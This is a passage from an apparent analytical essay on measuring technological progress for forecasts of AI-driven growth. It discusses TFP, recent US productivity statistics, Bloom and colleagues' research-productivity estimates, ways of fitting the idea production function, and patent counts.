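3. Customers buy more AI services, but how much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This is the percentage rise in the quantity of AI they buy, relative to other goods, when its relative price falls by one percent. If σ is 0.5, halving the price raises the relative quantity by 41 percent.

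4. Spending is price times quantity. With half the price and 1.41 times the quantity, spending on AI falls to 71 percent of its former level relative to other spending, and so does its weight.

5. The next doubling is as impressive technically as the first, but it adds only 0.5 points.

The table continues the example for ten years and for two other values of σ. Each cell gives AI's share of spending, then total TFP growth per year.

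| Year | AI productivity relative to the rest | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1%; 1.7% | 1%; 1.7% | 1%; 1.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.18%; 1.1% | 1%; 1.7% | 5.4%; 4.7% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.03%; 1.0% | 1%; 1.7% | 24%; 17.9% |

With σ at 0.5, total growth slows down while AI becomes a thousand times more productive. Even if AI services became infinitely productive, output would end up only about 2 percent higher than without any relative gain in AI. With σ at 1.5, the same technical progress leads AI services to dominate the economy within a couple of decades.

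The case with σ below one is an example of Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes to play a piece as it did two centuries ago. The musicians' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying the services that are hard to improve, those services take up a growing share of spending, and the growth rate of the whole economy increasingly depends on them.

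John Wentworth, who writes about AI and its theory, concludes that real GDP would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI. Goods whose prices collapse lose almost all their weight, so the curve mostly follows the goods that technology has not transformed. This effect is real, but the small weight isn't necessarily a mistake. When computation is nearly free, extra computation is worth little to someone who is short of housing or nursing care. Official American indexes also update their weights every year, so they count each price fall at the weight the good had at the time. They mainly miss the benefit of goods that are entirely new or free.

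The example also leaves out AI's most likely effect on TFP, which is to raise productivity in the industries that use it. A 10 percent improvement in industries that make up 30 percent of the economy would raise economy-wide TFP by 3 percent. Gains limited to a small industry would add much less. In the customer-service experiment, the average worker resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. If customer service were 2 percent of the economy and every firm did as well, the result would be a one-time increase of about 0.3 percent in economy-wide TFP.

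Recent sector data are consistent with this arithmetic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that service industries, led by retail trade, accounted for 0.7 of the 1.1 points that TFP contributed to private business growth in 2024. TFP grew fastest that year in retailing and agriculture. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that output per hour in the information sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

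### The latest American figures

The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual growth rates, in percent, for private businesses outside farming. Labour productivity is output per hour of work.

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Capital and labour combined | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
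| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

TFP has grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but more slowly than in the early 2000s. Its growth rate roughly halved between 2024 and 2025. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to a later release that the Targeted News Service summarised in November 2026. In 2024, it rose in 13 of 21.

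All of these figures are published late and then revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate for 2025 in March 2026, using six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90. It revised its 2024 figure to 1.5 percent, from 1.3 percent in an earlier version of *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs*. It also revised its 2024 industry figures three months after publishing them, because of new employment and census survey data, according to its *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026). Figures for detailed industries take even longer. The bureau's *News Releases* page lists 2023 TFP for 86 manufacturing industries under June 2026.

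Labour productivity figures come out sooner because they don't require an estimate of capital, but early figures are also subject to revision. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent. The bureau has published a rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter. Growth over the full year to that quarter, a steadier measure, was 2.1 percent, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

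The San Francisco Fed's quarterly TFP series, updated in August 2026, shows growth of 1.1 percent over the year to the second quarter, but a fall of 0.4 percent after adjustment for utilisation. Within that year, the annualised growth rate of the adjusted series went from 2.4 percent to minus 2.2 percent. American technology is unlikely to have advanced in the autumn and retreated in the spring. The adjustment removes one source of noise, but the quarterly version does not correct for market power or for the movement of resources between firms.

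### What analysts attribute to AI

Labour productivity growth has clearly risen. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) calculates that output per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent from 1996 to 2004. It is less clear how much of the increase is due to AI and how much is technological progress as measured by TFP.

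Sytsma splits labour productivity growth into its parts and compares 2010–19 with the period from 2023 to mid-2025. The contribution of capital deepening (more or better capital per hour of work) rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year to 0.9. The contribution of labour quality rose from 0.2 points to 0.4, and utilisation-adjusted TFP improved only modestly. Data centres and chips are capital, so an AI investment boom would produce roughly this pattern before firms had learned to use AI well. Sytsma stresses that the comparison is descriptive and that other causes could explain the changes.

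The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a statistical model. In the model, productivity growth fluctuates around either a high or a low average, and stays in one state for years before switching to the other. With data through 2025, the estimated probability of being in the high-growth state is 57 percent when productivity is measured as output per hour, but only 21 percent when it is measured as TFP.

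Labour productivity also sped up before TFP did in the mid-1990s, and the computer boom followed. When the researchers gave their model only the data up to 1997, the probabilities were rising but far from conclusive. Even this test was easier than forecasting at the time would have been, because it used revised figures that nobody had then. The parallel is a reason not to take 21 percent as evidence against a coming boom, but one earlier episode is only weak evidence for expecting one.

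Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and they think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They say most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. *The AI Moment?*, an essay by San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly, likewise reports that most economy-wide studies find limited evidence of a significant effect.

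The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls. Fortune (2026) describes research in which executives perceived larger gains from AI than researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue. Solow made a similar observation in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

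None of this rules out a software intelligence explosion, because the software that AI companies improve has little weight in the economy until other industries use it.

### Whether TFP should measure innovation at all

Alexey Guzey, a writer on science and its institutions, argues that TFP is the wrong measure of innovation. His main evidence is that American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. If TFP tracks technology, the United States became less technologically advanced in a decade when semiconductors, crop yields and life expectancy all improved. Over longer periods, Italian TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, and British TFP was lower in 2019 than in 2003. Guzey presents these declines as a reductio ad absurdum of how Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors used TFP in their study of whether ideas are getting harder to find.

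He also objects that economic statistics miss most of the value that digital technology provides. If Google earns $5 a month from showing someone ads, but that person values its search engine at $500 a month, the statistics count 1 percent of the value.

Defenders of TFP answer that it measures how much technology contributes to output under the conditions of the time. Energy prices soared after the oil shock of 1973, so machines and processes designed for cheap energy became less productive, and a decade of inventions did not make up for the loss. Britain's TFP peaked in 2007, just before the financial crisis, and Italy's decline may be due in large part to capital and workers stuck in unproductive firms. None of these cases involved a loss of technical knowledge. The $500 figure for search engines is a guess. Household appliances saved families many hours of housework a week in the middle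 of the twentieth century, and the statistics largely missed that too, so it isn't clear that the share of benefits missed by the statistics has grown.

The defence justifies TFP as a measure of economic performance, but it requires abandoning the claim that Guzey attacked. An oil shock or a banking crisis can push TFP down for a decade, so TFP can't be a record of what researchers discovered. *Draft for comment* adds that ideas do not appear in TFP until firms use them widely. A slowdown in commercialising or adopting ideas therefore looks the same in the data as a slowdown in research.

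The idea production function cannot represent such a decline. Its right-hand side is positive whenever anyone is doing research, so technology in the model can only rise. Fitting the equation to American TFP therefore requires treating 1973–82 as random noise around a rising trend, and the estimates of λ and β then depend partly on how large and persistent that noise is allowed to be.

### How well TFP meets the requirements

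TFP has a strong advantage over the other measures for forecasting an explosion of the whole economy, because its link to the feedback loop follows from its definition. One percent more TFP means one percent more output from the same capital and labour. If people save a constant fraction of the extra output, the capital stock eventually grows too, and with a capital share of 0.4 the total gain in output is about 1.67 percent. A forecaster can therefore estimate how a given rise in TFP would affect the resources available for research and investment. TFP has no such link to a software explosion, because forecasters cannot infer from national TFP how much AI research a chip can perform.

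TFP is also mostly independent of research input, except for the R&D that official statistics deduct as capital. It is harder to find a research input series that matches TFP, because a nation's TFP reflects research done anywhere in the world. The next section covers what economists have used.

TFP measures short-term changes poorly. The bureau revised TFP growth for 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, and the same proportional revision to every year would by itself raise an estimate of r by 15 percent. Averaging over a decade or more reduces such errors, so TFP can be used to calibrate models on long historical periods. But an explosion lasting a year or two could end before the bureau replaced its preliminary figures.

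TFP does worst on the requirement of stability once AI does the work. Growth accounting classifies chips and software, and therefore AI systems, as capital. Suppose a new generation of AI does twice as much work for the same money. If statisticians measure the improvement correctly, its users have twice as much AI capital, and their extra output counts as capital deepening. The technological progress then appears only in the TFP of the firms that make the chips and software, and if those firms are abroad, it does not appear in domestic TFP at all. If statisticians miss the improvement, the users' gain appears in their own TFP instead.

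The weights on capital and labor would change at the same time. Trammell and Korinek describe machines that build more machines, which can make output grow very fast with no further rise in TFP. As these machines replace workers, capital's share of income approaches one, and measured TFP growth is then close to output growth minus capital growth. If capital and output both grew 30 percent a year, measured TFP growth would be near zero even though the economy was doubling in size about every two and a half years.

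## Research productivity and the returns to research effort

Research productivity is the growth of a technology per effective researcher, so calculating it requires a measure of progress, such as TFP, and a measure of research effort. How fast it falls gives an estimate of β. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated it for the American economy, computer chips and several other fields, and concluded that it was falling in all of them. Takeoff models often use values of β from this paper.

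### Turning research spending into researchers

In a working paper of 2017 that sets out the method in detail, Bloom and colleagues start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If an economy's technology grows 2 percent a year with a million researchers, research productivity is 2 percent per million researchers. In Romer's growth model this number is constant, an assumption that Bloom and colleagues tested.

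One measure of research effort divides spending on research and development (R&D) by the average annual earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of people the money could have hired, rather than the number who actually worked on research. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million when a scientist earns $80,000. By this measure, the industry has 1,000 effective researchers both times, even if half the money goes on equipment.

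Dividing R&D spending by wages has two advantages. If laboratories expand by hiring less able people at lower pay, those people count for less. Dividing by wages also keeps the comparison with Romer's model fair. In a growing economy, inflation-adjusted R&D spending rises simply because everyone is richer, so dividing growth by that spending would show falling research productivity even if a constant number of researchers kept growth constant.

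For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure progress by TFP growth, averaged over decades. They add back the contribution of R&D capital, which the official US series deducts. They measure research effort by investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films.

### What they found

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of American researchers rose by a factor of 23, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity is TFP growth divided by the effective number of researchers, so it would have fallen by a factor of 23 even if TFP growth had been steady. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The decline was interrupted only in the 1990s, when TFP growth increased by more than research spending did.

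The measure of progress for computer chips is the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the semiconductor research of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment and found that it had grown 18-fold by 2014, so each doubling by then took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

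Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, and its productivity fell by a factor of 52. With research on herbicides and pesticides included, effort grew only fivefold and productivity fell by a factor of 12. For cotton, research productivity falls under the narrower definition but rises under the wider one.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs approved each year, a number that showed little trend while research effort grew ninefold. For cancer and heart disease, they estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on the disease. Years of life saved per cancer trial fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The figure had been rising before 1985, so research in a field can become more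 productive for a while before it becomes less so.

Case studies may be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded American companies that reported R&D spending. They measured progress as growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms. These data are the weakest of the set, because much besides research affects a firm's growth. Clancy points out that a firm can earn more just by entering a larger market. The baseline sample also leaves out any decade in which a firm shrank, although the results barely changed when they relaxed that rule.

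Guzey and a co-author object that every technology may run into diminishing returns while inventors keep starting new ones. Steam engines stop improving, for example, but then someone develops the electric motor. Studies of single technologies can't answer this objection. Economy-wide figures partly can, since TFP includes gains from new kinds of product as well as better versions of old ones. The objection could still hold if all the added research went into improving existing products and the number of people inventing new kinds stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues concede this possibility but consider it unlikely.

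### From falling productivity to β

Dividing both sides of the idea production function by I gives research productivity in terms of the model:

research productivity = θ·A^(−β)·I^(λ−1)

If λ is one, the last term disappears and research productivity depends only on A. Each one percent rise in technology lowers research productivity by β percent, so an estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of technology. For chips this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. For the American economy, research productivity fell about 5 percent a year while TFP grew about 1.5 percent, which gives more than 3. The working paper's exact figure is 3.4, and the published article's is 3.1.

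The table shows the working paper's estimates. The last column is 1/β, which equals r when λ is one. Medicine has no β because its measures of progress are not growth rates.

| Field | Measure of progress | Research productivity, change per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | TFP | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009, seed research | Yield per acre | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
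| Corn, with crop protection | Yield per acre | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009, seed research | Yield per acre | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | Yield per acre | +1.3% | −0.9 | none |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Approvals per year | −3.5% | none | none |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011, clinical trials | Years of life saved | −7.2% | none | none |
| Listed firms, three decades | Sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

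Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have by far the lowest positive β. This is because the rate of decline is β multiplied by the growth rate of technology, and chips improved more than twenty times as fast as TFP. Bloom and colleagues suggest that strong demand for computing justified adding many researchers to the field, who then used up its opportunities faster.

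Bloom et al. (2020) also conclude that chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any field they studied, but this result depends on how we measure chip progress. They used transistor counts, which grew 35 percent a year. If we instead measured chips by their value to users, and that value grew 2.2 percent a year, the same research series would give a β of 3.1, matching their published figure for the economy.

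Choosing a different value of λ changes β but hardly affects r. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with λ = 0.75, which means that doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by 68 percent. With this adjustment, research productivity in chips fell 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8. That lowers β from 0.19 to 0.15, but r is still 5.1. For the economy, β falls from 3.4 to about 2.6 and r stays at 0.29.

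They give several reasons for preferring λ = 1. Their wage adjustment already allows for less able recruits. Researchers probably duplicate each other's work more when their number doubles in a year than when it doubles over decades, so the long-run λ may be higher than the short-run one. Other economists have suggested that λ exceeds one because researchers help each other. However, Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. The short-run λ would be the relevant one for a sudden surge of AI researchers, but the long historical series don't measure it.

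### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Measured research productivity can fall because the number of researchers grows, but also because progress is expressed as a percentage. In Clancy's example, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant from 1980 to 2008, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields rose from about 100 bushels to about 150, the same annual gain fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Ideas for improving corn therefore got harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, but not if progress is measured in bushels.

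Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises technology by a fixed percentage. They call this definition a convenience and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series questioned why a constant percentage should be the benchmark. The benchmark comes from Romer's model, where it was a simplification. According to *Draft for comment*, Romer wrote that exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

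The idea production function contains both benchmarks. With λ = 1, multiplying both sides by A gives the absolute gain per year:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·I

If β is zero, a constant research staff produces constant percentage growth. If β is one, as in the corn example, the same staff adds the same amount every year. If β is above one, the amount it adds each year shrinks.

The fields differ sharply when research productivity is measured by absolute rather than percentage gains per researcher. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each effective researcher therefore added some 165,000 times as many transistors per chip per year in 2014 as in 1971. In the economy as a whole, TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s while research productivity measured in percentages fell 41-fold, so the absolute gain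 per researcher fell by a factor of about 13. For corn, with research on crop protection included, it fell by a factor of about 6 from 1969 to 2009. The medical results don't depend on percentages, since Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life directly and still found a decline in most series. The use of percentages therefore explains all of the apparent decline in research productivity for chips, but only a small part of it for the economy as a whole.

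In the software loop, an explosion occurs if β is less than λ, even if β is above zero. When λ = 1, this condition means that a fixed research staff makes larger absolute gains as technology advances. The condition can hold even if research productivity falls for decades, as it did in chips.

### Did the researchers change, or the economy?

Even people who accept the percentage definition disagree about why research productivity fell. The cause matters because β is supposed to describe the technology itself, and some of the proposed causes would disappear if AI did the research.

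Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the decline in research productivity to a fall in the average ability of researchers. When research was a small profession, it attracted people with unusual talent for it. As its share of the workforce grew, it drew in people with less. Using earnings data for researchers and other workers, they estimate that average ability has fallen substantially. They call this effect transitory, whereas diminishing returns to knowledge are permanent. The share of people doing research can't rise forever, and when it stops rising, this decline in average ability stops too.

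In principle, the wage adjustment corrects for this problem, because less able researchers should earn less. But Bloom and colleagues use the average earnings of college graduates, who may also become less able on average as more people go to college. If so, their wage series would rise too slowly, and they would overstate the growth in research effort. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of wages. Even the right wage for an average researcher, however, might not reflect what the last person hired contributes.

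If a decline in researchers' average ability has reduced the growth of American research input by one percentage point a year since 1948, a steady-growth estimate of r would rise from 0.27 to 0.34, still well below one. The correction would matter more for forecasts of automated research, because every copy of an AI system is as able as the original. A β estimated from an expanding human workforce would therefore overstate how hard it would be for AI researchers to find ideas.

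In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and co-authors (2025) examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, using patents linked to American firms over 46 years. Patents per researcher increased, and the relationship between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents declined. On this account, Bloom and colleagues blamed research for a slowdown that began elsewhere in the economy. The argument relies on patents being a consistent unit of ideas, which the next section examines. It also can't explain most of the economy-wide decline in research productivity, since slower growth of every kind contributed a factor of only 1.8 out of 41. But it does suggest that r is too high, because part of TFP growth never came from research.

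Clancy finds more agreement about the data than the arguments suggest. With few exceptions, studies of firms in Germany and China, and of industries in a range of countries, show that steady percentage progress takes more and more research. Institutions could also be responsible for this, so Clancy doesn't conclude that nature is running out of easy discoveries. Companies have withdrawn from basic science, scientists have grown older on average, and careers depend more on citations. Bloom and colleagues add that firms may now do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. An economy could reverse these trends, so treating them as part of β may make future progress look harder than it has to be.

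### Four ways to fit the equation

Bloom and colleagues assumed a value for λ and calculated β from it. Erdil and colleagues ask whether the data can determine both. They compare four methods, each needing more statistical modelling or prior assumptions than the last.

1. The naive method is the shortcut r = g_A/g_I, which is reliable only in steady growth. Suppose a research staff never changes in size. According to the idea production function, technology still improves, because A^β rises in proportion to all the research done so far. But the growth rate of research input is zero, so the naive r is infinite whatever the true value.

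2. Linear regression uses the logarithm of the equation, ln(growth rate) = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln I, and fits a straight-line relationship. It is quick, but it breaks down when technology declines, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. American TFP has fallen in several years, so Erdil and colleagues did not use this method for it.

3. Maximum likelihood adds random noise to the equation. For every combination of λ and β, a computer calculates how probable the observed history would have been, and the researcher picks the combination with the highest probability. It performs best when data are plentiful and the noise in the model resembles the noise in reality. Different assumptions about the noise can change the estimates substantially.

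4. Bayesian estimation begins with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it using whatever data exist. Erdil and colleagues applied it to linear programming, a method for finding the best solution to problems such as scheduling, where they had just one measurement, a ninefold gain in software efficiency over twenty years. Before they used it, their 90 percent range for r ran from 0.03 to 37. Afterwards it ran from 0.25 to 3.1, with a median of 1.08.

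One measurement narrows the range surprisingly far. Part of the narrowing comes from assumptions, including that the idea production function is correct, which one measurement can't test. The narrowed range still includes values above and below one.

### The weak link between research and American TFP

Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation by maximum likelihood to the US data that Bloom and colleagues used, for 1948 to 2014. TFP grew 1.41 percent a year and research input grew 5.15 percent, so the naive r is 0.27. The fitted r was 0.25, close to the naive value.

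The separate estimates of λ and β were much less precise. The best-fitting λ was 1.33 (standard error about 0.8), and the best-fitting β was 5.4 (standard error about 2.5). A λ of zero, meaning that research has no effect on TFP growth, fitted almost as well. If research had no effect, chance alone would improve the fit this much about 13 percent of the time. Erdil and colleagues also refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and λ was negative in six of them, which would mean that more research slows progress.

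The difficulty comes from how steadily the two series grew. When TFP rises 1.41 percent and research input rises 5.15 percent, input grows as the 3.65th power of TFP. The idea production function then becomes:

growth rate = constant × A^(3.65λ − β)

Growth stays steady only if the exponent is zero, so β must equal 3.65 times λ. The pair λ = 1 and β = 3.65 fits the data just as well as λ = 0.5 and β = 1.83. So does λ = 0 and β = 0, in which case technology grows 1.41 percent a year regardless of what researchers do. All these pairs have the same r except the last, for which r is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined.

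Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by studying departures from steady growth, for example by checking whether TFP growth rose when research spending surged in one decade. The American series contain too few such episodes for this test.

Forecasters need an estimate of λ as well as r, because r affects whether an acceleration lasts, while λ determines its initial size. Suppose AI suddenly multiplied the research workforce by 100. Technology would at first grow 100 times as fast if λ = 1 and 10 times as fast if λ = 0.5, and its growth would not change if λ = 0. All three values fit the American record about equally well.

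Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove American TFP must have other reasons for believing it. They say this strengthens Guzey's criticism that Bloom and colleagues chose a poor measure of research. A test on data this uninformative would probably miss a real effect, so the result is not evidence that research is useless. The estimates are as compatible with a λ of 2 as with a λ of zero. If we assume that λ is positive, r is 0.25 with a standard error of only 0.06, but that precision depends on the assumption.

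### The chess estimate

Stockfish provides much better data than a national economy. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2023, plus a daily record of testing. Testing and efficiency didn't rise together, so the researchers could estimate λ and β separately. Their estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, both with standard errors below 0.1.

Together they give an r of 0.825, with a 95 percent range from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. This puts r clearly above zero, but even one of the best datasets available isn't enough to establish whether r is above or below one.

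The fitted parameters also explain why the naive method gave 2.4. With an r of 0.825, testing that grows 23 percent a year would support long-run efficiency growth of about 19 percent a year. Stockfish improved 55 percent a year because it was far from that steady state and still had easy gains to find, but the naive method attributes all of that improvement to growth in testing. The same error will tend to occur in any young field where research effort grows modestly. AI research is also a young field, although its research effort has grown much faster.

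In 2020, the developers added a small neural network to evaluate chess positions, and the resulting jump in efficiency had a large influence on the data. Erdil and colleagues allowed for such jumps in their noise model and included this one in the data used for fitting when they tested the equation's predictions. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version in which test runs affect progress as under the version in which they don't. This is useful evidence, but a few unusual months could change the result. The count of test runs also excludes the research on neural networks that made the jump possible.

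### How the wrong input series distorts r

A steady-growth estimate of r uses the growth rate of research input, so an error that stays a constant share of the total doesn't affect it. For example, if the official figures include films and novels, and these always make up a tenth of the total, r is still correct. Errors whose share changes over time do bias r. If American research input really grew 3 percent a year instead of 5.15 percent, r would be 0.47 instead of 0.27.

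Estimates for chips can vary widely depending on how research input is calculated. Bloom and colleagues calculated it in several ways, and the table gives some of their results converted into β and r, with λ = 1 and chip density growing 35 percent a year.

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, weighted by the share of their patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 0.14 | 7.3 |
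| Baseline | 18-fold | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 0.39 | 2.6 |

Intel made many of the best-known chips, but its research spending alone would overstate how fast the industry's research grew. In 1971 Intel was a small company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, and its later growth was largely catching up with the rest of the industry. A forecaster who used a leading AI company's research budget as the input for the whole field would make the same mistake and get an r that was too low.

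Research from outside the field causes a related problem. American firms use ideas from other countries, so the right input for American TFP may be world research, and r would change if world research had grown at a different rate from American research. For chips, Bloom and colleagues argue that help from other sciences would raise research productivity, so it can't explain a decline, but that holds only if the help didn't shrink over the period.

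A series can also have the right growth rate but the wrong fluctuations. Erdil and colleagues give the example of using patent applications to measure research effort. A change in patent law could double applications without changing research or technology. The fitted λ would then be too low, because the equation would treat the extra applications as extra research effort that had no effect on technology.

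When promising fields attract more research, economists usually try to isolate the effect of that research by finding an instrument, something that changes research effort but doesn't affect progress in any other way. A cut in research funding for unrelated political reasons might qualify. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for Stockfish and didn't find a convincing one.

Forecasters choose which measure of research input to use by judgement, and that choice can change the estimate of r by more than the standard errors suggest. In principle, they could compare how well each series fits, since the right one should explain progress best. But if American research input barely improves on a model with no research input, small differences in fit can't identify the best of several imperfect series.

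### Using the ratio in an explosion forecast

Research productivity is a ratio, not a measure of technology, and its link to the feedback loop depends on what is in the numerator. Higher TFP raises the output available for further research, and more transistors per chip can supply more computation to AI systems, but better corn yields do almost nothing for corn research. The values of β for crops are therefore useful as examples of diminishing returns, but not for forecasting explosive growth.

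The decline in the ratio refutes Romer's assumption that more researchers always bring proportionally faster growth. It can't confirm that researchers caused the growth, because dividing by any unrelated series that grew 23-fold would produce the same decline. The chess data support a causal effect, but only for one program.

The ratio works best for calibrating r over several decades in a field with a well-defined community of researchers. Bloom and colleagues average TFP growth over whole decades to remove noise, which leaves eight readings since the 1930s. The ratio would give almost no information about an explosion that took a year or two.

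The wage adjustment would no longer measure research effort correctly if AI did the research. Suppose a laboratory spends $200,000 on computation that does the work of 100 scientists, each of whom would earn $200,000 a year. Dividing the spending by a scientist's wage gives one effective researcher, although the laboratory has done the work of 100. If progress speeds up accordingly, research productivity appears to rise up to 100-fold, as though ideas had become easier to find, even if β is unchanged. To correct the figure, statisticians would have to know how much human research work each dollar of computation replaces. Wage and spending data don't show this, and the amount would change with every new generation of AI.

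## Patent counts and other counts of discoveries

Counting patents doesn't require measuring the level of technology, because each patent is a separate, dated product of research. Teresa Fort and co-authors found that patents per researcher rose, but this is evidence about progress only if the average patent represents about the same amount of progress every year.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, in return for a public description. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a specialist. Statisticians can count applications, granted patents, or patent families, which group the patents that protect one invention in several countries.

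Measured growth in patenting depends heavily on which applications are counted. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2026), inventors filed a record 3.9 million applications in 2025, 6 percent more than the year before. But WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) shows that international applications, which seek protection in many countries at once, grew only 0.7 percent in 2025 and an average of 0.1 percent a year from 2020 to 2025.

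### What one patent adds to technology

To use patents in the idea production function, a forecaster has to assume how much one patent adds to technology, A. If P is the number of patents per year and c is a constant, the main options fit one equation:

dA/dt = c·P·A^m, and therefore growth rate = c·P·A^(m−1)

The table applies it to an economy whose technology now grows 2 percent a year and whose inventors produce the same number of patents every year.

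| What each patent adds | m | Growth now | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | 0 | 2% | 1.3% | 1% |
| A fixed percentage | 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| A percentage that rises in proportion to A | 2 | 2% | 4% | infinite |

In the last row, technology reaches a singularity in year 50 even though inventors never patent more than they do today. The patent count is the same in all three rows, so telling which one is right requires a second measure of technology, such as TFP.

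Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses the case in the middle row to explain why decades of growth in American research employment had raised neither the number of patents per year nor the rate of productivity growth. In Kortum's model, researchers try new techniques at random and patent those that beat the best existing one. Each patented technique improves on the previous best by the same percentage on average, so a steady number of patents per year produces steady productivity growth. But the best technique becomes harder to beat as it improves, so the number of researchers must keep growing to produce that steady number of patents.

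### Patent stocks and a low β

The other approach treats the accumulated stock of patents, S, as the level of technology. The yearly flow of patents is then the increase in the stock, and the idea production function becomes:

P = dS/dt = θ·S^(1−β)·I^λ

In *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (2000), Michael Porter and Scott Stern fitted an equation of this kind to international patents from a panel of wealthy countries. They found that a country's flow of new patents rose roughly in proportion to its own stock, which implies a β near zero, as in Romer's model. They also found that a larger stock in the rest of the world made it harder for a country to produce patents, because its inventors had to improve on more existing technology.

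Pooled estimates also tend to give a low β. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira that found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. If β were 0.1 and λ were 0.5, r would be 5, compared with an r of about 0.3 for American TFP.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of scale. If the patent stock grows 5 percent a year and TFP grows 1.4 percent, TFP is proportional to the stock raised to the power 0.28, so a β of 0.3 for patents corresponds to a β of about 1.1 for TFP.

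A β near zero can also come from how the data are constructed. The stock is the sum of past flows, so if patenting grows at a steady rate, the flow is automatically proportional to the stock. A country whose companies file two patents for every invention will also have twice the flow and twice the stock of an equally inventive country whose companies file one. Statistical controls can remove permanent differences between countries, but slow changes in filing habits will still look like ideas building on earlier ideas.

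### Weighting patents by importance

In *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990), the standard survey of the subject, the economist Zvi Griliches stressed that a few patented inventions have great economic value and most have little. Economists have tried three main ways to give important patents more weight.

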